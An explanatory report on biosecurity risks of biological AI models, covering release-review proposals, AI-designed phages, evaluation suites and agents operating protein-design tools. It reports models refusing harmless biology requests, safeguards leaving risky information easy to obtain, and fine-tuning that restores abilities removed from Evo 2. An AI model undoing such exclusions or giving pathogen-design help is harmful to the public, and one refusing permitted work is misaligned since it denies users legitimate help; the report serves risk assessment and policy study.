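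Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues published a detailed proposal for doing this, *AI and biosecurity*, in *Science* in August 2024. They called the protein designers' voluntary commitments, which two of them had signed as supporters, a crucial first step. But they pointed out that society doesn't rely on scientists' promises alone to protect human research subjects or keep deadly viruses contained. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often know little about biosecurity, and there was no agreed standard for evaluating the risk.

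They proposed that a US federal agency examine a narrow class of models before release. A model would qualify in either of two ways:

- its developers used a very large amount of computing, such as more than 10^26 operations, and very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data;
- its developers used less computing, but trained it on especially sensitive data that few people have, such as new data linking viruses' genes to their capacity for pandemic spread.

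The agency would test whether the model could substantially help someone create a pathogen capable of causing a major epidemic. Testers could use harmless organisms as stand-ins, and the agency would decide in advance which results counted as dangerous. It would begin with "a presumption toward openness", but if a model failed the test, the agency could limit access or require the developer to offer the model only through an interface. Bloomfield and colleagues also wanted the agency to have enough funding to review models quickly.

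All other biological models would be exempt. Bloomfield and colleagues thought that trying to control a large share of AI research would probably do more harm than good. The exemption would cover the tools most biologists use, including RFdiffusion and AlphaFold. It would even cover Evo 2, which was trained on public genomes. No biology training run in Epoch AI's survey comes close to the first criterion.

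That makes the proposal much milder than "government review of biological AI" sounds, but it could also miss a dangerous model. Bloomfield and colleagues took their computing threshold from the general one in President Biden's 2023 order, not the far lower one for biology. A model trained with 10^25 operations on public data would escape review even if it were dangerous. They anticipated some of this by asking Congress to let regulators adjust the definition. The criterion about sensitive data looks better targeted, because a scientific model's abilities depend heavily on its training data.

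They expected the models of 2024 to show no substantial risk on the tests they described, but wanted the system in place before that changed.

### What the tools could do in early 2025

The National Academies committee tried to establish how much biological tools added to what an attacker could already do. The US Department of Defense sponsored the study, which appeared in March 2025. The committee looked at three harmful uses, from the simplest to the most complex:

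| Harmful use | What available tools could do | Possible scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a toxin or another single molecule | Design new versions and redesign known ones | Probably local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Model a few specific traits, with too little data to do much more | Epidemic or pandemic, if tools improved |
| Designing a new virus from scratch | Nothing; the committee knew of no dataset that could train such a tool | Epidemic or pandemic, if it became possible |

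The tools were therefore most useful for the least catastrophic harm. The committee added that AI didn't necessarily make designs easier to produce physically, though better automated laboratories might. These findings support open release for most of the tools available at the time. They weaken the argument for restricting tools because of pandemic risk, although a local attack with a designed toxin could still kill people.

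The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy instead of rules based on guesses about future models. The government would watch for particular datasets and abilities, and look more closely when one appeared. For example, if researchers established clear links between viruses' sequences and the severity of disease, that should prompt tests of whether models could use those links to design a more dangerous virus. The committee treated data as the earliest warning sign because a model usually needs a good dataset before it can gain a new ability.

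The committee also urged the government to collect more biological data for AI and make much of it public. These recommendations can conflict, because research on how viruses cause disease is useful for vaccines but may also produce the data that should trigger a warning. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) reports that Michael Imperiale, a co-chair of the committee, suggested weighing the risks and benefits of such research. His suggestion is sensible, but it leaves the hard decisions to whoever does the weighing.

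### The AI-designed bacteriophages

Six months after the committee reported, Hie's team posted a preprint on the Arc Institute's bacteriophage project, in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the final paper by King, Driscoll and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in August 2026.

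The team used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, with a well-studied natural phage as a template. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team generated thousands of candidate genomes and selected nearly 300. Sixteen worked, just under 6% of those the team managed to build. Some beat the natural phage in direct competition, and a mixture of the 16 killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage.

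Taken literally, this contradicts the committee's finding that no available tool could design a new virus. Evo 1 was already public when the committee reported, and Evo 2 had come out the month before, but no one had yet shown that these models could produce a working virus with further training and a lot of laboratory work. Judging a model's risk only once, on the day of release, is therefore difficult, because some of its abilities may be discovered only after thousands of people have copies.

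The phages' novelty is disputed. Pappas reports that they were more than 90% similar to certain existing ones. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a post by a blogger with an academic background in phages, argues that they weren't really novel. It compares the study to training a chatbot on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the opening line and the plot, and then being impressed that it can write poetry. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on unpublished papers, praised the laboratory work but complained that the team hadn't compared the model with explicit baselines. Without them, it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. However, King and colleagues found that one of their phages used a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the natural one, which suggests more than simple copying.

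The committee's finding still holds for the viruses it was most worried about. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory, though they thought the barriers were falling.

Commentators drew very different conclusions from the study:

- Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, thinks the risk is lower than with chat models, because few designs work and someone has to test each one. He also expects the data for training genome models to remain limited.
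- Víctor de Lorenzo, another biologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, sees possible cancer treatments if the method extends to viruses that infect more complex organisms, but also "worrying scenarios".
- Doni Bloomfield, the lawyer who led the 2024 proposal, told Pappas that nobody should extend the work to such viruses without safeguards.
- Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for legally required screening of DNA orders in a commentary published alongside the paper.
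- eukaryote doubts that the work will do much for medicine and wants it to stop.

García Ojalvo's argument is more reassuring about novices than about experts. A 6% success rate would stop a novice working alone, but Hie's team needed only a few hundred attempts. The difficulty of testing human viruses is a better protection. Phages are unusually easy to test because they need only a dish of bacteria, while testing a human virus would be far slower and could kill the people doing it.

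eukaryote's position seems odd at first, because the person least impressed by the result wants the strictest response. But someone who expects little medical benefit has little reason to accept even a modest risk. Most of the others value phage therapy more highly, so they prefer safeguards to a halt.

### RAND's roadmap and the question of timing

RAND, an American research organization, published a roadmap in August 2026 with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Steph Guerra, its lead author, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She could have meant the most dangerous thresholds or most of the dangerous ones, but either way she thought there was still time to prepare.

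Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes how the RAND team would manage access to risky information, make weapons materials harder to get, look for signs of misuse and deter attackers. The team counts good public-health preparation as a deterrent because attacks are less attractive when they are likely to fail. Guerra is more concerned about open biological tools and data than about those drug companies keep private, though she also thinks it is good that biologists share so freely. She would build large new datasets for medicine and restrict only the most easily misused ones to legitimate scientists.

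If nobody has crossed the worst thresholds, restrictions now could be premature, or they could be well timed because developers have not yet published anything they would badly regret. Which is right depends partly on how quickly dangerous abilities would follow the first signs of them. Allison Berke, also at RAND, told Pappas that researchers don't know whether early signs of viral design would lead to full ability within six months, within a year or more slowly. They also don't know how well a model can extrapolate from general data to a particular virus.

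If the gap is only six months, waiting for proof would be dangerous, because Congress rarely legislates that fast and the weights might already be public. Berke thinks American lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration". Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, says policymakers also worry that overregulation would delay useful research. A strict rule written today could easily restrict the wrong models.

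Legislators could avoid some of this by setting the triggers now and restricting models only when tests show that a trigger has been met, as the National Academies committee suggested. This would still require testing the few most capable models before release and deciding which results are unacceptable. Experts told NTI that the field has produced many evaluations without making that decision, so governments don't yet know how to act on the results.

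### When restricting one model makes a difference

An attacker who can't get a risky model may use another. The value of restricting a model therefore depends on how much better it is than the best available alternative, and on how long that lead would last.

| Situation | Example | What withholding the weights achieves |
|---|---|---|
| People can already download an equally good model | A new structure predictor no better than OpenFold3 or Boltz-2 | Almost nothing |
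| The method and data are public and other groups can afford the training | AlphaFold 3 in 2024 | A delay of months |
| The method and data are public but training costs millions | A genome model the size of Evo 2 | A longer delay, until costs fall or another well-funded developer publishes |
| The training data are private and hard to recreate | A model trained on a company's unpublished measurements | A lasting difference while both the weights and the data stay private |

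In the first situation, restriction mostly burdens honest users, who lose a tool or have to fill in forms, while dishonest users can download the alternative. A delay of a few months can be worthwhile, but only if someone uses it to improve DNA screening or test the model properly.

Restrictions on chat models can run into the same problem. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, but it doesn't offer protein design to general users of its most capable model. Anyone can still download the protein design model RFdiffusion3. Anthropic is therefore withholding an assistant that can do much of the work. That help matters more to a beginner than to an expert protein designer.

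The case for restricting a model is stronger when it was trained on data that others don't have. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) argues that where code and computing power are widely available, controls on data may be among the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological models. For a restriction to last, the developer has to protect the weights as well as the data, because publishing the weights gives away much of what the model learned.

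Laboratory validation can matter in a similar way. Suppose two design models perform equally well in computer tests, but one team has built several hundred of its model's designs and used the results to train the model further. Users of the improved model would waste less time on designs that fail, and a rival would have to repeat the experiments to catch up. Restricting the improved version could then make sense even if the original was public. This situation may become more common, as NTI's experts expect that within two to five years some models will design molecules, test them in automated laboratories and retrain on the results in a continuous cycle.

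Fine-tuning complicates the comparison, because the alternative to a restricted model may be an open one that someone has adapted. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks of Evo 1's release, other scientists had fine-tuned it for a harmless family of viruses outside its original training data. Evaluators should therefore consider what people could do by adapting existing open models with modest effort. Sometimes this will show that a restriction is pointless. But fine-tuning also means that a new open model may add more risk than its own test results suggest.

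The effect of a national restriction also depends on where the alternative models are developed. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had at least one author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing. An American rule would have covered most of the largest models in 2024. It would probably cover fewer now, because NTI reports that the gap between leading national AI programmes has narrowed and that the Chinese company ByteDance has expanded its work in biology.

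It is already too late to restrict some tools. Bengio and colleagues cite the Global Risk Index, a study in which 61.5% of the high-performing tools with the greatest misuse potential were fully open source. Withdrawing those tools now would mainly inconvenience new users. Governments would do better to focus on DNA screening, vaccines and the next generation of models, even when each new model is only slightly better than the last.

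### Do closed models hide what AI can do?

Restricting models can also prevent outsiders from seeing what the best ones can do, which NTI worries about with private drug-design models. People who write DNA-screening software or prepare for outbreaks might then plan for models that are a year or two out of date. Academics would also find fewer dangerous abilities because they would have fewer capable models to examine.

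But outsiders can learn about a model without its weights. The Francis Crick Institute tested AlphaProteo's designs without them, and a government laboratory could run confidential tests on a company's servers. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted their pre-release reviews to cover companies as well as universities, partly because they expected industry to build a growing share of the leading models. A government that required such tests would know more about private models than it does today, even if the public couldn't download them.

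Open release doesn't ensure that anyone checks a model for dangerous abilities, either. Evo 1's weights were public for about a year and a half before Hie's team reported the phages. Very few of the developers in Epoch AI's survey had tested their biology models for dangerous abilities. People who download a model usually want to use it for their own research, so the first person to look for a dangerous ability might be someone who wants to use it to cause harm.

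Guerra and NTI view private models differently because they are concerned with different problems. An outside attacker can't easily use a model that a drug company keeps to itself, as Guerra argues. But NTI is also right that nobody outside the company knows what the model can do, and a company that withholds a model for commercial reasons may never have tested it for misuse. No US law currently requires the company to run such tests or report the results, so outsiders have to rely on its own account of the danger.

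## Do evaluations built for chat models work on scientific tools?

Evaluations built for chat models mostly don't work on scientific tools. Companies test chat models by asking questions, which a model that reads and writes DNA can't answer. Researchers have other tests for such models, but few developers run them before release, and nobody has agreed on what result would be worrying. Parts of the chat-model approach are still useful, such as working out whom a model might help and what those people could do without it.

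### How developers test chat models

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide the biological tests for chat models into four kinds:

- Knowledge tests ask what a model knows, often through multiple-choice questions written by experts.
- Applied tests ask whether it can help with research tasks, such as interpreting a figure or finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol.
- Refusal tests check whether it turns down dangerous requests and answers harmless ones.
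- Uplift studies compare people who work with a model to people who work without one.

Chat models now do very well on tests of knowledge and practical advice. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that by 2025 the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists on this test, even though the experts answered questions from their own specialties. But experts write these questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

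BioTIER is a refusal test. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them from ordinary users, although Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists have answers to 149 of those. The other 144 are harmless, but the specialists wrote some of them to come close to a dangerous subject.

The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious, refusing 96.4% of the requests it should have refused but answering only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests. The most permissive model refused only 5.6% of the requests it should have refused, and no open-weight model refused more than about 47% of them.

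These scores can change without a new model. When the team retested four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the first round, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A company can adjust its filters at any time, so a refusal score describes a service on the day it was tested. BioTIER also doesn't check whether answers are right, so a model that gives confident but wrong answers scores as badly as one that gives expert advice.

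### Two studies of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether chat models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the trial measured their abilities rather than their safeguards.

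The participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks on five tasks, such as growing cells and joining pieces of DNA. Together the tasks resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the trial used a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The participants received no protocols, and their only training covered safety and how to use a chat model. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

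Only four of the 77 participants with chat models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The chat-model group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though this fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

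After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that chat models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chat-model group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It probably rules out a very large effect on these novices, but not a moderate one. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and the leading models have improved much since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. An AI industry group and Sentinel Bio, which also paid for Epoch AI's survey, funded the trial.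 Each had a seat on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chat model. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as keeping cells free of contamination may be easier for beginners to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. Heavy users of the chat models also did no better at growing cells than light users.

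Zhang and colleagues got a much more dramatic result from computer-based tasks. Their study had 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without chat models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding problems, each in only one of the two conditions.

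With chat models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use chat models or ask colleagues, so this doesn't show that a novice can replace an expert who has the same tools. Six of the eight problem sets also depend on the same ten people.

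The chat models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting risky information.

The two studies are compatible, because a person with a good chat model can choose the right answer about a cell culture and still kill the cells. Zhang and colleagues measured help with the thinking, while Hong and colleagues measured whether that help was enough for novices to complete the laboratory work. The laboratory trial is more relevant to predicting real harm, but it is far too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

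### Where the tests break down

A safety team that tried to run the same tests on Evo 2 would get stuck almost immediately. Evo 2 takes in DNA letters and returns DNA letters or a score, so nobody can ask it why an experiment failed. Pannu and colleagues, including MacKnight and Gomes, conclude that biological models "cannot be interrogated using LLM-specific methods".

Refusal tests also fail on tools like Evo 2, which has no way to decline a request and will try to continue whatever sequence a user submits. The closest it can come to refusing is producing bad output. Developers can try to cause this by leaving data out of training, but the evaluator is then testing whether the model lacks a capability, and must also assess how easily someone could add it. A host can test its own filters, but these don't cover downloaded copies. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026)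 makes the broader criticism that existing AI governance was designed around language models, with its emphasis on moderating content and refusing harmful requests.

Uplift studies could work with any tool, but these two recruited novices. Most novices would not know which sequence to give Evo 2, so a trial like that of Hong and colleagues would probably find no uplift from it. That result would be reassuring about novices, but it wouldn't address Sandbrink's concern that design tools could extend what experts can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also warns that policies written for chatbots may have limited effects for this reason. The assumption that users are experts may not hold much longer, since Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that agents can already choose and run some biological tools.

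An uplift trial with experts would be harder to organize. Hong and colleagues needed about 75 people per group, and few experienced protein designers have eight weeks to spare. Experts already use open design tools, so the comparison group would need those as well as a search engine, and the trial would have to measure how much the new model adds to them.

Then someone has to mark the answers. A multiple-choice test comes with an answer key, but there is no key for a DNA sequence that has never existed. An evaluator can quickly predict whether the sequence would work by using another model, but the two models may have learned from the same databases and share the same mistakes. For a firm answer, someone has to make the sequence and test it in a laboratory.

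Testing whether a model can produce dangerous designs could create the danger the test was meant to prevent. Pannu and colleagues report that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use something harmless as a stand-in. A proxy is informative only if a model's skill with the harmless thing tracks its skill with the dangerous one, which isn't guaranteed. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* compares 41 sets of measurements on viral proteins with 33 on cellular proteins. The models predicted the effects of mutations less accurately for the viral proteins, so an evaluator who had used cellular proteins as a proxy would have overestimated their accuracy on viral ones.

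Evo 2's training data left out viruses that infect people, so its success with phages is weak evidence of what it could do with human viruses.

### What evaluators can measure instead

One option is to check how well a model predicts real sequences that it didn't see in training. The evaluator reveals a sequence one letter at a time and records the probability that the model gave to each correct letter before seeing it. The usual summary is called perplexity:

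perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N letters)

Here N is the length of the sequence and p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter at each position. A model that gives the four DNA letters equal probability has a perplexity of 4. If it always gives the correct letter a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A low score means the model has learned the patterns in that kind of sequence, but it doesn't show that the model could generate a new sequence that works.

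A related test gives the model the beginning of a known gene and compares its continuation with the real one. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes such a test on versions of Evo, using familiar genes from bacteria and other single-celled organisms. The test is safe and easy to score, but a model could pass by having memorized the genes.

Evaluators can also compare a model's scores with the measured effects of mutations. In deep mutational scanning, a laboratory makes many slightly different versions of a protein and measures how well each one works. The evaluator has the model score the same versions and checks how closely its ranking matches the laboratory's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Laboratories have already published many of these measurements, so the evaluator doesn't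 need to handle anything dangerous.

Good scores on such a test can still mislead if nobody compares them with the scores of other tools. *Beyond the Black Box* tested Evo 2 on 309 labelled variants of a human gene linked to an inherited blood-vessel disorder. Given one variant likely to cause disease and one likely to be harmless, Evo 2 ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But only 13 variants were in the harmless group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 92%. On a smaller set of 39 variants that other programs had also scored, Evo 2 ranked 71% of such pairs correctly and AlphaMissense, an older DeepMind model, 94%. Evo 2 was useful, but someone with access to AlphaMissense would have gained little from it for this task.

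Small test sets can mislead safety evaluators too. *A systematic evaluation of the language-of-viral-escape model using multiple machine learning frameworks* revisits a model whose developers had checked some of its predictions against only 28 viral mutations, and finds that the pattern they reported didn't hold in a much larger set of measurements. A regulator who relied on the early result would have overestimated the model.

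Laboratory tests, such as the phage project, give the strongest evidence. In another test, researchers used Evo 2 to design DNA with a chosen pattern of accessible regions, which affects whether a cell can switch on nearby genes. The pattern then appeared in mouse and human cells, according to The Microbiologist. An evaluator can learn much more from the success rate of such experiments than from perplexity, but only about the kind of design that someone has tried to build.

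### What Evo 2's developers checked

Evo 2's developers wanted to know whether leaving viruses out of the training data had worked. The excluded viruses were those that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Before release, the team ran three checks, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe in the preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*:

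- They measured Evo 2's perplexity on sequences from the excluded viruses and found that it was high.
- They compared its scores with measured effects of mutations in proteins from viruses that infect people, and found no correlation.
- They tried directly to make it produce such proteins, and the output was effectively random.

In a fourth check, on fairness rather than misuse, the team tested whether Evo 2 interpreted genetic variants equally well for people of different ancestries. The team found that it performed comparably across populations.

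For the check on mutations, the team reused ProteinGym, a benchmark that researchers normally use to show how good their models are. Some safety testing therefore takes little extra work, because a developer who already runs such a benchmark only has to look separately at the results for viruses, where a low score is the safer result.

The checks showed that leaving out the data had weakened the model where the team wanted it weak, but they did not cover everything else Evo 2 might do. The developers also evaluated their own model, although they had help from biosecurity specialists, including Pannu, an author of both the Evo 2 preprint and the paper on dual-use capabilities.

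Journal review came too late to affect the release. The team published the weights in February 2025, and the final paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026.

Brixi and colleagues also warned that further training for a particular task might get around the exclusion, so their scores describe only the model as they released it.

### A reusable test, and the problem of fine-tuning

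In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) turned similar checks into BioRiskEval, a test suite for open-weight genomic models. They started with a threat model, a description of who might misuse a model and how. In theirs, someone has the model's weights and wants help with a harmful virus. They then chose a test for each kind of help the model might give.

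| Ability | Material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the sequences of viruses that infect people | About 10.2 million published sequences | Perplexity |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | About 156,000 variants from 16 published datasets | Rank correlation |
| Predicting how severe an infection will be | 369 published results from mice | Correlation between predicted and measured values |

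All of this material already exists, so a developer can run the suite on a computer and compare the result with other models. The severity test is the weakest of the three because 369 results for one type of virus in one strain of mouse are too few to generalize from with much confidence. A model could also do well on the whole suite without being able to design a working virus, because none of the tests require it to.

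Wei and colleagues also tested fine-tuned versions of Evo 2 and found that further training could restore some of what its developers had left out. This kind of testing is essential for an open-weight model, because a reassuring score for the original is weak evidence of what someone could build from it. A company that hosts a model can decide whether to offer fine-tuning, and can reasonably concentrate its testing on the version it serves.

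It is hard to know how much fine-tuning an evaluator should do. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model for an afternoon may underestimate what a determined group could do in six months. An evaluator who assumes unlimited data and computing is more or less training a new model, and will learn more about the data than about the original weights. It would help to fine-tune an older public model in the same way and compare the two. If the new model ends up no better than the old one, releasing it adds little. If it does much better after the same training, its original weights are providing something new.

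*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues for evaluating a model during an embargo before its public release. The evaluation would have to account for what the model might gain from more biological data, including private data that outsiders can't inspect. An academic group could fit in a few weeks of testing while preparing a paper, but it would need someone who knew how to run the tests.

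### Rating tools without running them

There are far too many scientific models to test each one like this. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools uses written material about the models to try to identify which ones deserve attention. RAND Europe produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank.

Zakaria, who works at RAND Europe, describes how the researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, ranging from protein engineering to software that plans experiments, and selected 57 of the most advanced. They rated each of these on its maturity, how easily people could get it, and what its documentation showed about abilities relevant to misuse, then combined the ratings into a single score.

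RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* put 13 of the 57 tools in a "Red" group of high concern and 15 in an "Amber" group that needs case-by-case review. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action, even though all 57 were among the most advanced tools.

The researchers rated the tools without running them, so a Red rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown a tool to be dangerous. Zakaria recommends urgent testing of the priority tools. Reading is much cheaper than testing and creates no hazard, but it depends on how developers describe their work. A tool could be rated too high if its developers exaggerate what it can do, and an ability that nobody has written about would not count. A rating of Evo 1 in early 2025, for example, would have missed the phages.

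In the index, 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open-source, so reclassifying one of them would change that share by almost eight percentage points. Using the share to show that risky tools tend to be open is also a problem, because the researchers scored availability along with other factors. If being easy to get raises a tool's score, as seems likely, open tools had a better chance of being rated Red.

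The researchers withheld sensitive details, and outsiders can't look up the ratings of individual tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the 57 finalists. As with Epoch AI's safeguard data, the secrecy has drawbacks. A university group can't check whether its own tool is rated Red, and other scientists can't dispute the rating.

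Ratings like these also go out of date quickly. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and the full set of tools came from 76 countries. RAND is therefore building a continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which would use automated searches to find new tools and a language model to help screen them initially. Experts would then review the priority cases. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would get the detailed assessments.

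RAND also plans a calculator for developers. A laboratory would enter its model's characteristics and release plans, then receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND says this would not be a safety certificate. The estimate's accuracy would depend on the answers, and a developer who has never tested a model may not know what to enter. Still, the calculator could help the many academic groups that have no biosecurity specialist and now judge the risk themselves.

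### Which abilities to test for

Evaluators also need to agree on what to look for. Pannu and colleagues recommend a list of abilities rather than a list of dangerous organisms, which would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals. Biologists can now give an organism a new trait using parts of another, so a model might help with something dangerous that isn't on a list of organisms. Such a list can also make people less watchful for threats it leaves out.

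Scientists and US officials have argued for years about which laboratory experiments are too risky to run without special oversight. Pannu and colleagues matched the categories that came out of those arguments with abilities that an AI model might have. Their top priority is anything that could help start a pandemic in people, animals or plants. They rank toxins lower because toxins don't spread from person to person. In their 2025 paper, they judged that only one of their examples had been fully achieved and scientifically validated.

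This seems the right way to begin, but most of the work remains. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities they name are generic and that someone still has to turn each one into a standard test. An evaluator can easily check whether a sequence belongs to a listed virus, but deciding whether a model could "make a pathogen spread more easily" takes judgment, and the test for a genome model would differ from the test for a protein-design model.

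### Deciding what a score means

Much of the reasoning behind chat-model tests also applies to scientific models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that a claim about AI and biological risk needs both a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it. It found that most existing research on chat models and biological tools was early, speculative or limited in its methods. Wei and colleagues' suite meets the first requirement better than most because they specified the attacker before choosing the tests.

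Comparison with experts also works for scientific tools, with some changes. Evaluators of a chat model ask whether a novice using it can match a specialist. For a design tool, it is better to compare a specialist who has the new tool with one who has the best tools already available.

Companies that make chat models also say in advance what result would make them act. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly have reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for biological weapons, but not the higher one, and added strong safeguards. People who disagree with either judgment still know what the company was trying to decide.

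No comparable threshold exists for a model like Evo 2. Pannu and colleagues want developers to specify, for each test, what level of ability would be unacceptable and what action would follow. Suppose a laboratory finds that its new genome model predicts the effects of viral mutations with a rank correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the best public model. Nobody knows how much easier this improvement would make it to create a dangerous virus. The laboratory could judge the improvement trivial and publish the weights, or judge it alarming and withhold them, without breaking any agreed standard.

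More data would help with part of this. Bengio and colleagues say the main gap in the evidence is between measured abilities and estimates of real risk. Most tests examine one tool at a time, but an attacker might combine several, so the results could be too high or too low. Companies and researchers also withhold some results because they are sensitive, which makes it harder for others to improve the tests. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system for developers and governments to share these results.

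But better measurements won't settle how much risk is acceptable. That depends on how people weigh a small chance of a pandemic against faster work on vaccines and rare diseases, and biologists have no special authority to decide it for everyone else. NTI's experts complained that this decision hasn't been made. A rough threshold would sometimes be wrong, but developers would at least know before training what result would stop them from publishing the weights.

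## What changes when a chat model operates scientific tools?

Even a good threshold for one model may not account for what two models can do together. A university group might publish a protein-design tool because only specialists can run it, and a company might release a chat model because it designs proteins poorly on its own. Both decisions could be reasonable until someone connects the chat model to the tool, because the chat model can supply the expertise that the tool used to require.

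That expertise was a barrier. A user has to know what to submit and how to read the result, but also has to pick the right tool, install it, choose settings and work out why the program crashed. An agent can do much of this when asked in ordinary language. NTI reported in spring 2026 that general coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had made the code behind biological tools more accessible than dedicated scientific agents had in mid-2025. OpenAI offers a plug-in with GPT-Rosalind that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

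Neither field's norms adequately cover a chat model with safeguards operating a tool without them. If the chat company stops its agent from using the tool for something dangerous, the tool's openness matters less, at least for people who need the agent's help. But someone can run an open-weight chat model and an open tool on the same computer, and then no company can refuse the request.

### How well agents use protein-design tools

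*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents use protein-design tools for work with dual-use potential. The researchers, at SecureBio, divided a design project into one planning task and eight tasks that carry out the plan. They gave 15 chat models ten attempts at each task and scored every attempt from 0 to 1. They also recruited 11 human experts for three of the tasks and barred them from using AI. They withheld the details of the project to avoid helping anyone misuse the tools.

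Seven models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best among the other eight. The table below groups the tasks by skill and averages the scores where a skill covers two tasks.

| Skill | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Finding and preparing data | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
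| Choosing tools | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Applying biological knowledge | 0.34 | 0.43 | Not tested |
| Running the design tool | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Judging the results | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The models' plans were much more complete than the experts', but the experts had only an hour to write theirs, and an AI grader checked each plan against a list of steps and details. This setup probably favours a model, which can write several pages in a minute.

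Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts' average score at running the design tool, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below it. The seven experts who had used such tools before averaged 0.94, and the other four averaged 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4's score falls between those two averages, though four people are too few for a firm comparison. An agent may therefore already replace some of the practice that a trained biologist would otherwise need.

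Both models were weakest at applying biological knowledge, such as working out a design strategy, and this would spoil most attempts at a whole project. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating a model's chance of completing the project by multiplying its rates of perfect attempts on the eight tasks. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model with at least one perfect attempt at every task, and its rates give:

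1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.03

It would therefore complete the project without an error about three times in 100. A person who checked each step could probably raise that figure. But the researchers had installed the tools in advance, which spared the agents some tedious work, and nobody made and tested the designs in a laboratory.

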